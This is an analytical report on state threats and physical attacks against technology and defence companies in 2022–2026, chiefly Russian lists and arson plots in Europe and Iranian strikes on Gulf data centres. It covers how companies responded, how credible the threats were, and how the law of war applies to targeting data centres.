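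Vorontsov argued that the United States and its allies were taking part in the war indirectly by using civilian satellites for military purposes, according to EarthSky. He did not name SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet network, but The Moscow Times listed Starlink among the private systems that had proved critical to Ukraine, along with Maxar's and Planet Labs' imaging satellites. According to CSIS's *Russia Threatens to Target Commercial Satellites*, Ukrainian troops were using Starlink to communicate across the battlefield, and commercial images helped track Russian forces.

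The American government replied that any attack on US infrastructure would meet with an appropriate response, according to DW's *Ukraine updates* (2022). Russia had the means to attack a satellite, because it had destroyed one of its own with a missile in 2021. But it is not known to have struck a commercial satellite with a missile since the speech, and Starlink went on serving Ukraine. Deterrence may have helped, but Starlink also consists of thousands of small satellites, so shooting down one would hardly affect the service, and hacking or jamming is cheaper and easier to deny.

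Armed groups have also made open threats, though with fewer means of carrying them out. In February 2016 supporters of Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, released a video threatening Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Jack Dorsey of Twitter because their companies were removing Islamic State accounts. Both companies continued to remove them.

### Russia's list of drone makers

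The Russian defence ministry's list of April 2026 was much more specific than Vorontsov's speech. It named 11 "branches of Ukrainian companies in Europe" and, separately, 10 foreign makers of components, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry publishes list of European drone manufacturers* (2026). The 21 entries covered 12 countries, of which only Israel and Turkey were outside the European group that the ministry was complaining about. TASS's *European companies manufacturing drones for Ukrainian army* (2026) gives the cities, including London, Munich, Riga and Prague, and the drones that Russia says each company makes.

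The ministry objected to what it said was a decision by European leaders on 26 March to produce more drones for Ukraine and pay for new factories in their own countries. It called this a "creeping transformation" of those countries into Ukraine's "strategic rear". *Potential targets* (Doval, 2026) reports that the ministry also said Europeans ought to know the companies' addresses and "the true causes of threats to their security". The timing of the statement suggests a more immediate reason as well. The day before, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had been in Berlin, where Germany agreed a four-billion-euro defence package and showed him drones made by joint German-Ukrainian companies.

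The ministry did not say it would attack anyone. But Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote on X that it was "a list of potential targets for the Russian armed forces" and that the timing of any strikes "depends on what comes next". Medvedev often makes extreme threats, including nuclear ones, but this one carried more weight because the addresses came from the ministry that commands the armed forces.

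One Munich address on the list turned out to be a residential building, as a reader of Meduza noticed. The list also included 3W Professional, a Hanau company that has made model aircraft engines for more than 40 years, according to heise online's *Moscow declares Munich "Ukrainian hinterland"*. The entry most closely linked to AI was Airlogix, a Ukrainian startup. According to heise online, this entry probably referred to the startup's new joint venture with Auterion, whose software lets drones fly themselves.

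Here too, most of the responses came from governments. The Czech Republic demanded an explanation, and on 20 April Germany summoned the Russian ambassador and said it would "not be intimidated", according to RFE/RL's *Germany Tells Russia Threats Are 'Unacceptable' After Arms Makers List Published*. None of the listed companies is known to have stopped supplying Ukraine because of the list.

### Arson and assassination plots in Europe

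Russia is not known to have struck any of the listed sites with missiles or drones, but arsonists have targeted other similar companies. In March, before the list came out, someone set fire to a site in the Czech city of Pardubice owned by Archer-LPP, a Ukrainian maker of thermal imaging devices. In August, Estonian authorities detained two suspects over an arson attack on Milrem Robotics, which supplies Ukraine with unmanned ground vehicles. The Kyiv Independent's *Slovak police thwart arson plot targeting Ukrainian drone maker Skyeton, company confirms* mentions both attacks.

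The most serious plot that police are known to have stopped targeted Skyeton, a Ukrainian company with a drone factory near Prešov, Slovakia. Police arrested two men in Slovakia on 25 August, and a third suspect in Hamburg. They seized petrol mixed with polystyrene, which makes a crude napalm, and a hand-drawn map of the factory. About 70 people were in the building at the time.

Slovak police said the suspects were acting on commission but did not say for whom (Lopatka, 2026, *Suspects planned arson attack on drone maker Skyeton, Slovak prosecution says*). Skyeton blamed Russia and said the Slovak factory made drones for Western customers, while its factory in Ukraine supplied the Ukrainian army. If so, a fire there would have done little direct harm to Ukraine's forces.

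On 3 September someone in a passing car threw firebombs onto a Rohde & Schwarz building site in Munich, according to The Straits Times' *Defence firms targeted in Germany arson attack*. Rohde & Schwarz makes secure communications equipment for the German and other militaries. The site was opposite the headquarters of Helsing, which develops AI for military use and makes drones that Ukraine has used in battle. One device started a small fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested two Bulgarians.

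It is not clear which company the attackers were targeting. The firebombs landed on Rohde & Schwarz's land, but Helsing is the better-known supplier of Ukraine. This matters to AI labs because an attack meant for Helsing would be one of the few physical attacks on an AI company with a probable link to a state. The Kyiv Independent's headline, *Germany links arson attack near Ukraine-supplying drone maker Helsing to Russia's GRU*, names Helsing but not Rohde & Schwarz, though the article says only that the attack took place near both companies' headquarters.

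German investigators suspect that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was behind the Munich attack. They also say that the same group planned the attack on Skyeton, according to The Insider's *Bulgarians detained over Munich arson were part of GRU-linked group*, which relays a report in the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* based on information from unnamed security officials. The German government had formally accused Russia over a different incident, in which a drone carrying explosives was found in August near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. Russia was probably involved in Munich and Prešov too, but the public evidence is weaker than for Leipzig.

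None of these companies' sites was on the defence ministry's list. The list had no entries for Slovakia or Estonia, and its three German entries did not include Helsing or Rohde & Schwarz. The GRU is part of the armed forces, so it could presumably have used the ministry's addresses. As in the Gulf, a company's absence from the list did not mean it was safe.

By October, Western intelligence services were warning the heads of European defence companies that Russia was increasing its efforts to kill them, according to five *Financial Times* sources cited in Meduza's *Russia is plotting to assassinate defense industry executives in Europe* (2026). The targets reportedly included the leaders of small firms that make drones or their components. In 2024, journalists had already reported a Russian plan to assassinate Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, and NATO later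 confirmed that it had known about the plan.

The newspaper's sources said the GRU has also changed its methods. It used to rely on lone recruits found online, but now works more closely with criminal gangs and assigns reconnaissance, logistics and the attack itself to different people. One source still called many of the attempts amateurish and easy to stop. An intelligence official said the main aim was "still psychological", because Russia wants people "to think twice before doing business with Ukraine". That would explain why Russia might persist with attacks that often fail.

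### What was new in 2026

The main change in 2026 was that states and media close to them published companies' locations, with the Russian defence ministry and Tasnim both identifying where particular companies had offices or factories. Vorontsov had named no company in 2022, and the agents who went to the Google executive's home in 2021 had worked in secret. A sympathiser with no connection to either government could act on the published locations, a danger that heise online pointed out when the Russian list appeared. A wrong address, as the one in Munich seems to have been, endangers whoever lives there.

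Russia also threatened much smaller companies than before. Google and Apple had lawyers, foreign offices where they could move staff, and the attention of the American government, but a maker of model-aircraft engines has far fewer such resources. Most of the companies on the list were in NATO countries that were not at war with Russia, while Iran's lists covered sites in states it was already bombing.

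Sabotage of European arms and transport sites had been increasing since 2022, so attacks on factories were not new. The larger escalation came in 2026, when Iran's armed forces hit commercial data centres.

### How the companies responded

| Date | Company | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2014 | Sony Pictures | Hackers destroyed data and threatened cinemas, North Korea blamed | Cancelled a film, then released it |
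| February 2016 | Facebook and Twitter | Islamic State supporters threatened their leaders | Went on removing the group's accounts |
| September 2021 | Google and Apple | Russia threatened to jail local staff | Removed the voting app in Russia |
| February 2022 | Viasat | Hackers disabled modems, Russia blamed | Replaced the modems and kept the network running |
| October 2022 | Operators of commercial satellites, none named | A Russian diplomat called such satellites possible targets | Starlink stayed in service in Ukraine |
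| 2024 | Mozilla | Russian censorship | Blocked add-ons, then restored them after five days |
| April 2026 | 21 makers of drones and parts | Russia published their addresses | No known withdrawal |
| August 2026 | Skyeton | Arson plot, GRU suspected | Blamed Russia and said it was "on the right path" |
| September 2026 | Rohde & Schwarz, perhaps Helsing | Firebombs, GRU suspected | Rohde & Schwarz said its site was "not affected", Helsing declined to comment |

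Google and Apple gave way when a government could arrest particular employees within a day and wanted something the companies could do in minutes. Removing one app in one country hurt their reputations somewhat but cost them almost no money. The drone makers had more reason to refuse Russia's demand that they stop supplying Ukraine. For some of them, supplying Ukraine was the whole business, so complying would have meant closing down, and Russia couldn't simply send police to their offices.

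Sony fits this pattern less well. It had no employees in North Korea, and the film had been expensive to make. But Sony depended on cinemas, which had no particular stake in the film and did not want to risk an attack on their customers. A threatened technology company could be in much the same position with its office landlord or, if it is a cloud provider, with its customers.

The table probably overstates how often companies defy threats. Companies that defy a threat have good reason to say so, as Skyeton did, but those that give in to one by dropping a customer or turning down a contract may never tell anyone. The public learned about the agents at the Google executive's hotel only six months later, and only because people who knew about it talked to a newspaper.

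## Working out what a threat is for and whether it is credible

A threatened company's useful options depend on the purpose of the threat. If Iran attacks companies because they supply the American military, a company might reduce the danger by giving up that work. If Iran wants to scare investors away from the Gulf, it may hit any expensive building, regardless of whom the owner supplies. If Iran mostly wants attention, a company on its list may be in little more danger than neighbouring companies.

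Iranian officials and news agencies gave several reasons for the threats in 2026. Four explanations have some support, and more than one can be true, since the IRGC, the military headquarters and civilian officials may have different aims.

### Four explanations of Iran's threats

The IRGC says it threatened the companies because they help the United States and Israel find and kill Iranians. In its statement of 31 March, it told the Americans, "You have ignored our repeated warnings to stop terrorist activities," according to Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* (2026). So the threat came with a demand to end the assassinations.

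Iran gave a similar reason in July, after heavy fighting had resumed. *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (WTOP News, 2026), a Spanish version of a CNN analysis, reports that Iran hit Amazon's data centre in Bahrain again on 21 July and wrote on Telegram that it had done so because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. (CNN dates the earlier attack there to 30 April, the day AWS issued its statement about the damage, but other reports date it to 1 April.) Amazon does share the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Companies should take Iran's stated motive seriously because Iran repeated it over several months and acted on it.

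The second explanation is retaliation in kind. According to Geopolitical Monitor, an American or Israeli strike on 11 March destroyed the data processing facilities of Bank Sepah, a large state-owned bank. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran wages economic war in hopes of outlasting U.S. and Israel* (2026) cites an opposition outlet's report that the facility was processing the March pay of Iranian military personnel at the time. The same day, Iran's military headquarters threatened American and Israeli banks in return, and Tasnim published its list of technology sites. Striking an American company's data centre would be a fairly close equivalent to striking an Iranian bank's computers.

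Iran did the same with energy. On the evening of 18 March Israel attacked South Pars, Iran's most important gas field, and within hours Iran attacked the Ras Laffan gas complex in Qatar, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The threat against the Stargate campus also fits this pattern, because it was conditional on American attacks on Iranian power stations. But the first strikes on Amazon came ten days before the attack on the bank, so they cannot have been retaliation for it.

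Iran may also be using the companies to put economic pressure on Washington and the Gulf states. It could not match American and Israeli air power, and decades of sanctions had left it with little foreign business to lose. The Gulf states depend on trade, finance and tourism, and had sold themselves to investors as very safe. Attacks on data centres, airports and hotels hurt their economies, which might lead them to urge Washington to stop fighting. RUSI adds that such attacks use up the Gulf states' stocks of air defence missiles. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, read Iran's message as "there are any number of ways we can raise the costs", in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026).

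In October *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, warned that another American attack would endanger data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables. In November Mohsen Rezaei told CNN that "the heart of the US economy" was within Iran's reach. Economic pressure also explains Iran's choice of targets unrelated to assassinations, such as the five energy sites it threatened on 18 March. American companies owned part of each site, according to Argus Media.

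Finally, the threats may be for publicity. Naming Apple and Tesla takes little effort and draws headlines around the world. Newser, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the IRGC labelled its post "Statement No. 51", so it was one of a long series. A threat can also empty an office without using a missile, which is useful to a force that is running short of them. On 10 March General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). But publicity can't be the whole explanation, because Iran attacked Amazon on 1 March without threatening it first.

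The IRGC's accusation is the easiest of the four to check, because a good deal is known about the technology American and Israeli forces used.

### Commercial AI and cloud services in the war

American forces used the Maven Smart System, a program built mainly by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how it works. The program puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition models find possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. An officer selects a target, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Officers used to need eight or nine separate systems for this. In exercises, about 20 people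 using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Anthropic's model Claude supplied Maven's language abilities. A language model lets analysts ask questions about the battlefield in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Claude was in daily use across most of the military, according to Washington Post sources cited in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that the system also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. These reports describe Maven as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much of this work Claude did.

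The American military has confirmed its use of AI only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of CENTCOM, said on 11 March that AI tools helped his staff sift data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name any products. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he said he had met teams "employing AI every single day", according to NewKerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

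So American AI companies helped the United States choose what to bomb. But the IRGC accused them of helping with assassinations, which the United States and Israel had left mainly to Israel when they planned the war. By its own count, Israel had killed more than 250 senior Iranian officials by the end of March. It recruited spies inside the regime and hacked street cameras, payment systems and internet hubs. A new, classified AI platform then searched the intelligence for clues to Iranian leaders' movements, Israeli officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). The article names no commercial supplier. NPR (2026) reported that Omer Benjakob, who covers cybersecurity for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, believes the Israeli military is developing its own AI systems.

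It is still plausible that an American company contributed to the assassinations, although no public evidence identifies one. In 2024 the Israeli military's top information technology officer, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, gave a presentation on how AI had helped in Gaza, with the logos of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud services on a screen behind her (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft cut ties in September 2025 with Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that later helped track Iran's leaders. But according to ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior officer said that other major international companies, which the officer did not name, were still helping the military with AI.

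There is also little evidence that the data centres Iran hit were doing military work. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's cloud contract runs on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps. That is true of the suppliers in general, but it does not show what was running in those buildings in the UAE and Bahrain. Maven runs on classified networks, which are separate from the public cloud. American forces do use AWS for the unclassified version of Claude, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, but they did not disclose whether the March strikes affected their operations.

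### The 18 names and the known suppliers

The table compares the IRGC's list of 31 March with what is publicly known about each company's military work. It also includes four companies that the IRGC left out.

| Company | Known military link | On the IRGC's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Main builder of Maven | Yes |
| Anthropic | Its model Claude works inside Maven | No |
| Amazon | Pentagon cloud contract, cloud services for the Israeli government | No |
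| Google | Pentagon cloud contract, cloud services for the Israeli government | Yes |
| Microsoft, Oracle | Pentagon cloud contract | Yes |
| OpenAI, SpaceX | Agreements to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks | No |
| Boeing, General Electric | Military aircraft and aircraft engines | Yes |
| Cisco, Dell, HP, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | General-purpose equipment and chips that armies and civilians both buy | Yes |
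| Apple, JP Morgan, Meta, Tesla | No known part in choosing targets | Yes |
| G42, Spire Solutions | No known part in choosing targets | Yes |

If the IRGC had compiled its list from published reports about targeting, Anthropic would have come right after Palantir, because newspapers had been writing about Claude's role since early March. One guess is that the IRGC left Anthropic out because the company had no well-known building in the Gulf, and another is that it did so because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Amazon's absence is even harder to explain, since Iran had already bombed it and justified the attack by citing military work.

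The companies that seem out of place on the list fit the other explanations better. Apple and Tesla are among the world's most famous brands, which suggests the IRGC named them for publicity. Threatening an American bank is an obvious response to the strike on Bank Sepah. G42 is central to Abu Dhabi's plans for AI, so threatening it puts pressure on the UAE. The list probably combined a core of real military suppliers with other companies that the IRGC added because they were well known or valuable.

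Iran's attacks match its accusation better than its list does. All the known serious damage was to Amazon, which does supply the American military. But Amazon is also the largest cloud provider, and many Gulf businesses rely on its expensive data centres, so a campaign of economic pressure would probably have started there too. With only one company seriously damaged, it is impossible to separate the two motives.

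Giving up military contracts would not reliably get a company off Iran's list, which included Apple and Tesla even though they had no known part in choosing targets.

### Could strikes in the Gulf cause an economic crisis in America?

The analysts CNN consulted for its 1 December article doubted Rezaei's forecast mostly because so little of the world's computing is in the Gulf. Jonathan Hjembo of TeleGeography said that only about 3 percent of commercial data centres are in the Middle East, according to Știrile ProTV. He expected attacks to turn the region against Iran without causing a wider collapse. Masha Kotkin of CSIS said that hitting data centres under construction would hurt the Gulf economies more than the American one by damaging the Gulf countries' reputation as safe places to invest. Gulf News' *Tehran raises stakes with data centre threat* cites an International Energy Agency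 projection that the United States will have about half of the global data centre market by 2030.

The analysts did think the damage could spread within the region. A data centre is of little use without a connection to its customers, and the undersea cables through the Strait of Hormuz lie so close together in Omani waters that one incident could cut several. Kotkin said that repairs need a specialised ship, insurance for it, calm water and a reasonable expectation that nobody will attack it. The last condition is hard to meet during a war. Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait would suffer most, though they also have connections over land. Verineia Codrean of EUROATLAS warned that several coordinated disruptions could overwhelm the spare capacity and seriously affect banks and communications.

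Rezaei could still be right, because his prediction was about share prices, which can fall even if no buildings are destroyed. Gulf News notes that AI has driven much of the recent growth of the American stock market. Attacks on a few famous projects might delay the industry's expansion, raise its insurance costs and push down technology stocks. How far they would fall depends on how much of the companies' value investors attribute to the Gulf, and neither Rezaei nor his critics gave a figure. The evidence so far supports the critics, since nothing like the crash of 1929 followed Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres.

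Iran has a better chance of damaging the Gulf's AI industry. Joe Dominguez, the head of the American power company Constellation, asked Axios "who's going to insure a $20 billion facility" if a $5,000 drone can destroy it. Iran's attack drones probably cost several times that, but still a tiny fraction of what a data centre does. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that the attacks were meant to create hesitation about the UAE's plans and had failed. That may have been premature, because in September OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Stargate campus. The six Gulf states have promised more than $2 trillion of AI-related investment with the United States, according to the CNN analysis that WTOP News carried, so they have plenty of reason to want Washington to avoid another round of fighting. Iran's threats could influence them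 even if Rezaei's forecast for America is wrong.

### Judging the threat of 31 March

To judge whether a threat is credible, a company can look at six things:

- capability: whether the attacker can do what it threatens
- intent: whether it seems to mean it
- specificity: how exactly it identifies the place and time
- record: what it did after earlier threats
- warning time: how long people have to get away
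- the cost of a false alarm: what it costs to act on a threat that comes to nothing

On 31 March a company with an office in Dubai or Manama could have assessed all six from public information.

Iran was clearly able to strike companies in the UAE. By 14 March it had launched 1,600 drones, 294 ballistic missiles and 15 cruise missiles at the country, according to Emirati defence ministry figures reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Most did not get through, but some did, including the drones that hit Amazon's data centres and one that damaged a building in Dubai's financial district on 13 March. But if the American figures were right, Iran's rate of fire had dropped sharply, so it was unlikely to hit 18 companies at once.

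The signs of intent were strong too. The IRGC has its own missiles and drones, so it did not need to persuade anyone else to carry out the threat, and it had committed itself in public. The threat was conditional on further assassinations, but companies should have assumed that the condition would be met within days, because Israel was frequently killing Iranian officials and had announced the death of the IRGC's naval commander only the Thursday before.

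In this threat, the IRGC gave a starting time and 18 names but no addresses. Its 18 March threat against energy sites had been far more precise. State media named particular plants in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE and said Iran would hit them "in the coming hours", according to Middle East Eye (2026).

Iran's record over the previous three weeks was mixed:

| Threat | Target | What had followed by 31 March |
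|---|---|---|
| 11 March | American and Israeli banks and economic centres in the region | A drone did minor damage in Dubai's financial district two days later |
| 11 March | Tasnim's 29 technology sites | No known strike on a listed site in the Gulf |
| 16 March | Sites of American companies, "soon" | No known strike on a technology company in the Gulf |
| 18 March | Named energy plants, "in the coming hours" | Iran attacked the Ras Laffan complex within hours, causing "extensive damage" |

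Iran had acted fastest when it named a plant and said it would strike within hours. Even then, a company could not rely on the details. Iran had named the refinery at Ras Laffan, but Human Rights Watch describes an attack on the gas facility there. Vaguer threats against whole categories of company had led to little or nothing. The threat of 31 March was in between, with a definite time but no place.

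The IRGC gave about a day's warning. That was enough time to empty an office, but Iran could have attacked before its own deadline, and the threat had no end date. After a launch, an attack drone would take roughly an hour to cross the Gulf, and a ballistic missile only a few minutes.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the precaution. Letting office staff work from home for a week causes little disruption, and Citibank and Standard Chartered had done so in Dubai earlier in March. Closing an office permanently is far more disruptive, and switching off a data centre would cause its customers much of the harm that Iran was threatening.

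A precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of a strike, L is the loss the precaution would prevent, and C is the cost of the precaution. Equivalently, it is worth taking if p is greater than C/L.

Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that Iran would hit one of about 30 offices in the following week, and that each office was equally likely to be hit. The risk to any one office would then be about 1.7 percent. Suppose also that a strike on a full office would cause harm that the company values at $50 million, and that a week of working from home costs $100,000. C/L is then 0.2 percent, which is lower than the risk, so the company should send its staff home. These figures are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if the risk were one-eighth as large.

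Moving the office abroad permanently, at a cost of $5 million, would make sense only if the risk were above 10 percent. The risk from one week of the threat is 1.7 percent, which is too low to justify the move. If the threat continued at the same level, the total risk would pass 10 percent after a little more than six weeks, so an open-ended threat can justify moving.

So on 31 March the threat was credible for the region, but an attack on any particular office was fairly unlikely. Emptying the offices made sense, but there was no strong case yet for leaving the Gulf. Amazon was not on the list of 18 companies, but it had more reason to worry than any of them because Iran had already hit it and data centres are easy targets. *Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes an article in which Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, calls data centres "large, relatively fragile"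 and says they have no air defences of their own.

### What happened next

Iran hit Amazon again the next day, hours before the deadline. A company that waited until 8 pm to send people home would have been too late if Iran had hit its building.

For the 18 listed companies, the threat turned out to be a false alarm, apart from the debris that hit Oracle's building in Dubai. Sending people home may still have been right, because with a risk of one or two percent a week, most offices that take precautions will never need them.

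Record was the most useful of the six considerations, since it pointed to Amazon, which Iran attacked yet again in July.

Rezaei's threat in November was weaker than the IRGC's in most respects. He named no site or date, and he made an attack conditional on a new American war, which would probably give companies some warning. He commanded the IRGC from 1981 to 1997, so he knows the organisation well, but Gulf News points out that the supreme leader has the final say over military action. But Iran's record was worse by then, and it had a new reason to retaliate because the United States had attacked an Iranian data centre, according to WTOP News. For most companies, the threat was a reason to prepare for a new war but not to empty their offices in December.

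### Official warnings

Companies can also get warnings from governments, which may know things that are not public. American companies abroad get security information mainly from the Overseas Security Advisory Council, through which the State Department shares it with businesses and other private organisations. American embassies also send security alerts to citizens who sign up. Companies can turn to the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about hacking. In Britain the National Protective Security Authority, which is part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, advises businesses on threats from other states.

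American intelligence agencies also have a "duty to warn". Under a 2015 directive, an agency that learns of a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must try to warn the intended victim, whether or not that person is American. The directive allows exceptions, for example if a warning would endanger the agency's sources. It covers threats to people, so it would not necessarily apply to a plan to bomb an unoccupied data centre.

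These channels work best for threats that develop over days or weeks, such as those behind the American warning to managers in Israel and the Japanese embassy's notice in Bahrain. Once a missile is in the air, only sirens and phone alerts from the host government are fast enough, because it and its allies operate the radars.

Companies in the Gulf also have to follow Iranian media, because Iran often announces its threats there first. On 18 March, anyone reading those outlets had a few hours' notice that Ras Laffan was in danger.

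## When the law of war allows an attack on a technology company

The law of war does not allow anyone to treat a whole company as a target, which is what the IRGC did when it listed 18 companies. One Palantir office could be a lawful target while another in the same city is not, and whether an employee can lawfully be attacked depends on what that person is doing.

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, covers how the sides in a war fight, and it binds them equally no matter who started it. A separate body of law, mainly the UN Charter, covers whether one state may use force against another. An attack has to comply with both bodies of law, so Iran could violate the Charter even by bombing a genuine military site in the UAE.

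### Which rules bind Iran and the United States

The most detailed targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, as the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt note in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. But most of those rules bind all three countries as custom, meaning practice that states generally follow because they regard it as law. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses the Protocol's definition of a military objective.

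| Rules | Source | Effect on Iran and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of prisoners, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands | Four Geneva Conventions of 1949 | Binding as treaties |
| Military objectives, proportionality, precautions | Additional Protocol I | Binding as custom only |
| Ban on reprisals against civilian objects | Additional Protocol I | Not binding as a treaty, and the United States disputes that it is custom |
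| When a state may use force | UN Charter | Binding as a treaty |
| Neutrality | Hague Conventions V and XIII of 1907 | Both signed, and many scholars also regard the rules as custom |
| Tests for when civilians take a direct part in hostilities | Red Cross guidance of 2009 | Not binding, though the rule it interprets is custom |

### When a building becomes a military objective

Under Article 52 of the Protocol, attacking a building is legal only if it meets two conditions. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must "make an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Anything that fails either condition is a civilian object.

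A data centre is not military by nature, as a tank is, so whether it can lawfully be attacked usually depends on its use. Klonowska and Schmitt write that storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would clearly be an effective contribution to military action. A military contract alone is not enough, so Amazon's share of the Pentagon's cloud contract does not make an Amazon building in Bahrain a target unless that building is used for military work. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on "the specific facility, at the specific moment".

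"Purpose" means intended future use. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer Just Security published in July, says the attacker needs evidence strong enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the building militarily. To bomb an unfinished AI campus such as Stargate UAE on this ground, Iran would have to show that a military was going to use it, not just that one could.

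Past use doesn't make a site a military objective. Anthropic built Claude partly with chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana, and The Intercept asked whether that made the site comparable to a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that it could be a target if it were currently being used to train the model for military operations, for example to classify objects better. So an AI lab's training site could become a military objective during a war and become civilian again when that work stopped.

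The advantage also has to be military. Frightening investors or pushing a government towards negotiations does not qualify, so Mohsen Rezaei's stated aim of causing an American economic crisis would not justify bombing a data centre. The United States takes a broader view and accepts attacks on objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it. Most states and commentators reject this view because almost any productive business could then become a target. Iran could make a stronger case for attacking profitable data centres under the American view than under the usual one.

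When in doubt, an attacker must presume that a building is civilian. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish a building's role before attacking it, whereas Iran said it had struck Amazon's data centres to find out what their role was.

An attacker must assess each site separately. Even if one bridge is a military objective, the next may not be, and Just Security rejects treating a whole sector or network as a target. The IRGC's list of company names therefore had no legal effect. Tasnim's list was more specific, but Iran would still have needed evidence that each address was a military objective.

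### Proportionality, precautions and warnings

An attack on a military objective is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. There is no formula for this. Lawyers assess what the commander could reasonably have expected before the attack, including indirect harm. If cutting a building's power would foreseeably stop a water plant and make people ill, the commander has to count that illness as part of the expected civilian harm.

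The attacker must also take all feasible precautions. These include checking the target and choosing the weapon, time and method that would do the least harm to civilians for the same military result. Attacking at night may be safer for office workers, for example, and hacking a system may achieve as much as bombing it.

If an attack may affect civilians, the attacker must give an effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit one, for instance because the attack depends on surprise. The IRGC's warning of 31 March was poor because residents could not tell which buildings to avoid or for how long. Even a good warning would not have made a civilian office a lawful target, and people who stayed would have kept their protection. Customary law also forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, but the IRGC presented its notice as a way to save lives, so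 it would be hard to prove that terror was the main purpose.

Iran sometimes described its attacks as retaliation. In law, a reprisal is an otherwise illegal act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law of war. Even under the looser customary rules, a reprisal must be proportionate, and a state may take one only as a last resort, after a demand and a warning, and with approval from very senior officials. The reprisal must also be directed only at the state responsible for the violations. Just Security concludes that Iran could not answer American violations by attacking a desalination plant in Kuwait. By the same reasoning, the strike on Bank Sepah did not entitle Iran to destroy a civilian data centre in the UAE, although Iran might reply that an American company owned it.

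### A data centre with one military customer

Suppose a data centre in a Gulf city has 499 civilian customers and one other, an army at war that runs a model there to find missile launchers in drone video. The army's enemy knows this and has a missile that can destroy the building but cannot hit only the army's machines.

If an army uses an AI model to help choose targets, the data center running the model makes an effective contribution to military action. Destroying the data center would interrupt that work, which is a definite military advantage. On the prevailing view, the entire building is then a military objective, even if nearly all its customers are civilians. The enemy must still weigh the civilian harm and consider whether it could disable the model by hacking instead.

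If the army has moved its AI model out of a building and is not expected to bring it back, the building is civilian again. The case is harder when the model is still running there but could restart elsewhere ten minutes after a strike. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that backups should not affect whether a strike offers a definite advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt also think such a strike would offer one, but they count the backups when they assess proportionality, because a strike that achieves less can justify less civilian harm. A ten-minute interruption would rarely justify leaving a city without essential services for weeks, though it might give the attacker a much greater advantage during a missile launch.

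**The attacker may not know where the model runs.** Suppose the provider has six data centres in the area and the attacker knows only that the model is in one of them. Each building then has a one-in-six chance of being the right one. The law sets no numerical threshold, but an attack on any one of the six would be a guess, and an attack on all six would destroy five civilian buildings. The attacker must find out more or leave them alone. Finding out more may be difficult, since Castellanos-Jankiewicz says cloud systems are often opaque "even to providers themselves". Klonowska and Schmitt say that how much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the context, including the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do.

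A building that is a military objective remains one if hospitals and banks share it, but the attacker may have to count far more harm. If patients would foreseeably die because doctors lost access to medical records, those deaths count. Being unable to use a bank account does not count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether it counts as harm in itself when a civilian system stops working without any physical damage.

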